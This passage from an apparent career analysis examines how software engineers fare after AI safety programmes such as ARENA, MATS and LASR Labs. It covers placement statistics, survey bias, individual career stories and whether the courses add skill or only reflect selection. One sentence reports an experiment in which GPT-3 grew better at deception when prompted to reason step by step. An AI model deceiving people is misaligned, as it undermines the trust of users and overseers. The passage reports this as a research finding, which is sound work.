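| ARENA 6.0 | 27 | 4 | At least 2 | 23, including one with an offer |
| ARENA 7.0 | 29 | None reported | 4 | 24 |
| ARENA 8.0 | 26 | 6 | 6 | 13 |

That makes 22 confirmed roles among 143 people, or 15%, but this isn't a placement rate. According to ARENA, all six people with jobs at the end of 8.0 had them before it began. Most of the eight in 5.0 also had their offers already, mainly as research scientists or doctoral students, and ARENA says they came largely because the course would help them do that work better. In 5.0 and 6.0, ARENA also counted offers to continue in safety work, so some of these people may not have been changing careers.

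ARENA doesn't say when the four people in 6.0 got their offers, and the timing is unclear for 4.0 too. A commenter on ARENA's report was impressed that four people had completed hiring processes during such a short course, and asked what would have happened without it. Judging by 5.0 and 8.0, some of them had probably started or even finished those processes before the course.

Among 55 participants, ARENA links only three hiring processes directly to the course or its office, one in ARENA 7.0 and two in ARENA 8.0. It calls the two in 8.0 "counterfactual placements", meaning they wouldn't have happened without ARENA, but both people were still going through the hiring process.

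The figures also don't include people who got jobs later. On the last day of ARENA 8.0, eight participants were applying for safety roles and five more planned to.

ARENA doesn't report outcomes separately for software engineers. At most one of the six jobs in 8.0 went to a working engineer, since the cohort had only one. The 8.0 figures are therefore almost no help in judging how engineers do.

ARENA expected to have a fuller picture of 8.0 over the following months, but it doesn't appear to have published a later follow-up of any cohort. In its calls for applicants, ARENA names places where alumni have gone but gives no numbers.

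Courses can track what their alumni go on to do. The organisers of one introductory AI safety course estimated from application forms that 18 of its 342 participants already worked on AI safety when they applied. They then looked each person up online, surveyed alumni in January 2024, and found 123 in roughly full-time safety work. The course can't be credited with the whole increase of 105, but that figure excludes people who were already in the field.

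Some participants usefully learn that the work isn't for them. Average confidence that AI safety was the right field rose in every cohort, including from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10 in ARENA 8.0, but two people in ARENA 4.0 became less sure. ARENA described the course as a comparatively low-cost way to find out whether the field is a good fit. A commenter disagreed, pointing out that a hackathon costs much less than five weeks with all expenses paid. Another commenter put the public grant for ARENA 4.0 at £245,895, or about £7,500 per participant.

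### What MATS and LASR Labs report

The fellowships publish much higher figures. LASR Labs reports that 90% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. In its call for applicants for summer 2026, MATS said it had supported 446 fellows over four years, and that about 80% of its alumni worked in AI safety or security and about 10% had co-founded AI safety startups.

An older MATS survey shows how much such a percentage can depend on who answers. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports that 72 people responded, 46% of the alumni of the first four programmes, and that 78% of them were working on alignment, including those doing independent research. These figures imply about 157 alumni, of whom about 56 said they were working on alignment. If none of the alumni who didn't respond were still in the field, the true share was 36%. If all of them were, it was 90%. The true share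 is presumably somewhere in between, but people who have left a field have less reason to fill in its surveys.

*Where do MATS alumni go?* examines a later survey, which 123 alumni answered in the third quarter of 2025. It describes the respondents as heavily skewed towards engaged and successful people, and treats what alumni say about MATS's effect on their careers as their own opinion rather than a measurement.

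Working in AI safety doesn't always mean having an employer, either. MATS followed up with the fellows who stayed on for its spring 2024 extension and found that within five months, 61% were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some safety-related work. But a third were doing independent research, so some of the 61% may have been living on grants or savings rather than a salary.

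It is also unclear which jobs count as AI safety work. In the 2024 survey, MATS lists three alumni who said they worked on AI capabilities, which means making models more powerful. One of them described the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic". One person who compiled statistics on fellowship alumni later admitted that they had no formal definition of AI safety work and relied on their own judgment.

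All these percentages overstate how much a fellowship helps, because MATS and LASR Labs choose applicants who already look likely to succeed in research. MATS then picks its extension fellows from that group. An engineer who has just finished ARENA can't assume the same odds, because they first have to get into one of these programs.

Few people seem to have moved directly between ARENA and MATS. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers 647 alumni of nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS. Seven people had moved directly between the two programmes, so at most about 3% of those MATS alumni had come straight from ARENA. This is partly because ARENA was very small until recently, with 11 participants in early 2024. The analysis doesn't cover LASR Labs, so it doesn't show how many people went there from ARENA.

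### Individual careers

First-person accounts give more detail, though most of their authors skipped at least one step of the usual route.

| Person | Background | Steps taken | Where the account ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Bailey | 3–4 years as a software engineer | Grant, MATS, funded interpretability project | Job offer from the British government's AI task force, about the end of 2023 |
| Developer who emigrated in 2022 | Senior software developer | Bootcamp, AI Safety Camp, ARENA, MATS | Working independently after two years |
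| Declan McKenna | iOS engineer | ARBOx, then ARENA's materials alone | Applying for fellowships |
| Zhang | Software engineer | ARENA's materials alone | Recently finished, November 2026 |
| Former developer in Canada | About five years in software | Master's degree in a policy field | No interviews, gave up in 2026 |

None of the five went from a software job through ARENA in London to a research engineering job. The developer who emigrated came closest but hadn't found a permanent post.

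Bailey is the clearest success, and ARENA plays no part in his account. In *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, he says he aimed to get into MATS when he should have aimed to do good research in a particular area. He applied to a wide range of mentors, and two accepted him, Beth Barnes and Owain Evans. He chose Evans, who worked on aligning language models, because Barnes worked on evaluations, which he expected governments and perhaps AI companies to ignore. He didn't know that Barnes's team, now METR, was already evaluating GPT-4.

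Evans's projects weren't ready when the fellows arrived. While they waited, Bailey and another fellow took a day or two to show that GPT-3 got better at deception when they prompted it to reason step by step. Evans asked them not to publish, in case the result helped people build more capable models. Bailey found the experiment exciting but felt he got little done at MATS overall.

Bailey then switched to interpretability. Two weeks later, in March 2023, the release of GPT-4 made people take evaluations far more seriously. He applied to MATS again, this time to work under the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, and had to complete a two-week research sprint with a partner. The partner did most of the work in the first week and then suggested that they finish separately. Bailey gave up after a couple of days, and the partner got in.

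By then Bailey had accepted six months of funding for his project with Bloom, and he ended up doing the engineering for it. Late in 2023 he applied for jobs in evaluations. He got far in Apollo Research's hiring process but didn't receive an offer. The task force that became UK AISI then hired him.

He thinks he could eventually have become decent at interpretability, but that an organisation would have done better to spend its money on other people. The daily work felt like drudgery and he rarely knew what to try next. He had neither problem in evaluations. If he had quit after the failed sprint, his story would have seemed to show that he wasn't suited to AI safety, when he was only in the wrong part of it. MATS helped because he met Bloom through it, but when he applied for jobs he relied on his software skills and his experience with language models.

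The former developer in Canada decided to work in AI policy, helping machine learning researchers and policymakers understand each other. They had studied philosophy at Oxford, worked in software from 2017 and burnt out by early 2023. They enrolled in a master's programme known for its government connections, wrote a thesis on how states should prepare for AI crises, worked through a machine learning course and completed a government internship.

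After graduating, they applied for every government job that sounded related to technology policy, and to every organisation affiliated with the International AI Safety Report that was hiring. They got no interviews, although people in government and at Mila, a Montreal research institute, had told them they sounded extremely well qualified. They say this was because there were few jobs, and because they had little direct policy experience and no good plan for getting interviews.

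The author tried neither ARENA nor research engineering, so this isn't evidence against either. It does show that encouragement from friendly contacts can be worth little. An engineer would learn more from one real application than from several people saying the field needs engineers.

ARENA's own reports describe another successful participant, Liza Tennant, though she wasn't a software engineer. She had a PhD from University College London, took ARENA 5.0 in spring 2025, and was a researcher at Google DeepMind when she returned to speak at 6.0 that September. But she specialised in reinforcement learning, and ARENA had her give a guest talk on it to her own cohort, so five weeks of teaching can't explain much of her success.

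People who have found a job also have more reason to write about how they did it. Bailey got enough questions from readers of his earlier post that he wrote a sequel. Someone who took ARENA, applied for jobs for six months and went back to web development would probably write nothing, and ARENA's last-day survey would have recorded them as applying.

### How experienced outsiders find the job market

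Thirteen professionals with an average of 15 years' experience told interviewers that entering AI safety was the most complicated career change they had made. They came from technology, policy, operations, law, consulting and communications. In the wider set of interviews, one person went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Seven said they could no longer put so much into the attempt.

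One employer said it received 670 applications for a single special projects role. Three organisations said they struggled to judge credentials from outside the field. Some recruiters looked for signs that candidates already belonged to the AI safety community, such as the events and programmes they had attended.

These interviews probably overrepresent frustrated people, because most of the job seekers contacted the writers after their earlier article about hiring. The writers also didn't separate people who had found work from those still looking. And many of the examples concern product, operations or policy jobs. Software engineers can at least prove their ability in a coding test, but fifteen years of managing government programmes is harder to demonstrate.

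Even so, technical hiring looks tough. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that hiring was "hyper-selective" and kept promising candidates out. It found that AI automation was raising the standard for human contributions. It also recommended giving people in training access to production codebases. Experienced engineers have already worked in many of these, which may give them an advantage over other applicants in this respect.

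### Would they have succeeded anyway?

*A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, by a MATS research manager, argued that the course benefits the field mainly as a signal to other programmes. Many participants had done safety research before they arrived, and at least four people had gone from the two-week ARBOx course to leading fellowships: two to LASR Labs, one to MATS and one to Anthropic's.

When challenged, the manager conceded that "signaling" might be the wrong word. The manager was arguing that ARBOx, ARENA and the fellowships choose people in similar ways, so anyone who gets into one has a good chance of getting into another, whatever they learn in between. That is selection, whereas signaling would mean that fellowships take applicants more seriously because they see ARENA on the application. An engineer who gets into ARENA could skip it and do just as well if selection explains everything,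 but if ARENA works as a signal, skipping it would hurt them even if the teaching were useless.

Hindmarch, ARENA's programme lead, agreed that the course has some signalling value, as any good programme does, but thought the evidence was weak. He took the success of ARBOx's alumni as a sign that a structured curriculum makes people better applicants. He also pointed to participants' ratings of their own skills before and after the course.

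Hindmarch then said that ARENA had looked at what happened to applicants near the borderline and found that attending did have an effect for them. This comparison is useful because people who just get in and people who just miss out should be about equally able. If those who get in do better afterwards, selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But ARENA hasn't published the analysis, so outsiders don't know how many people it covered, how large the effect was or what counted as a good outcome.

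Even a large, careful version couldn't separate the effect of skill from that of reputation, as Hindmarch acknowledged. The people who got in received the teaching, the contacts and ARENA's name on their CV together, while those who missed out received none of them. Employers could help by comparing the two groups on anonymous work tests, where ARENA's name can't influence the marking.

People who win a place but don't take it up would make another useful comparison. Between ARENA 5.0 and 8.0 there were 26 such cases, including three people who deferred to a later course. The careers of those who never attended would show how well the people ARENA selects do without its teaching. They wouldn't be a perfect control group, since one of them turned down the place for a job.

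The participants who already had jobs are good evidence that ARENA offers more than a signal to employers. All six people in ARENA 8.0 with confirmed roles still spent up to five weeks on an unpaid course, presumably for the skills or the contacts. The research manager didn't deny these benefits, and said people work much harder at ARENA than they would otherwise.

Lester reported that ARBOx participants agreed much more strongly that the course had built their technical skills than that it had helped them as a signal. He also thought much of its value came from confidence, motivation and a sense of direction. The commenter sturb listed the validation of being accepted among the most valuable things ARENA provided. People who feel validated may apply for jobs they would otherwise have ruled out, so acceptance can affect a career before any employer reads their CV.

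An engineer with no contacts in the field may gain more from ARENA's reputation than someone who already had a job offer when they arrived. ARENA's published figures can't show how much more, because they don't cover what happens to engineers after the last day.
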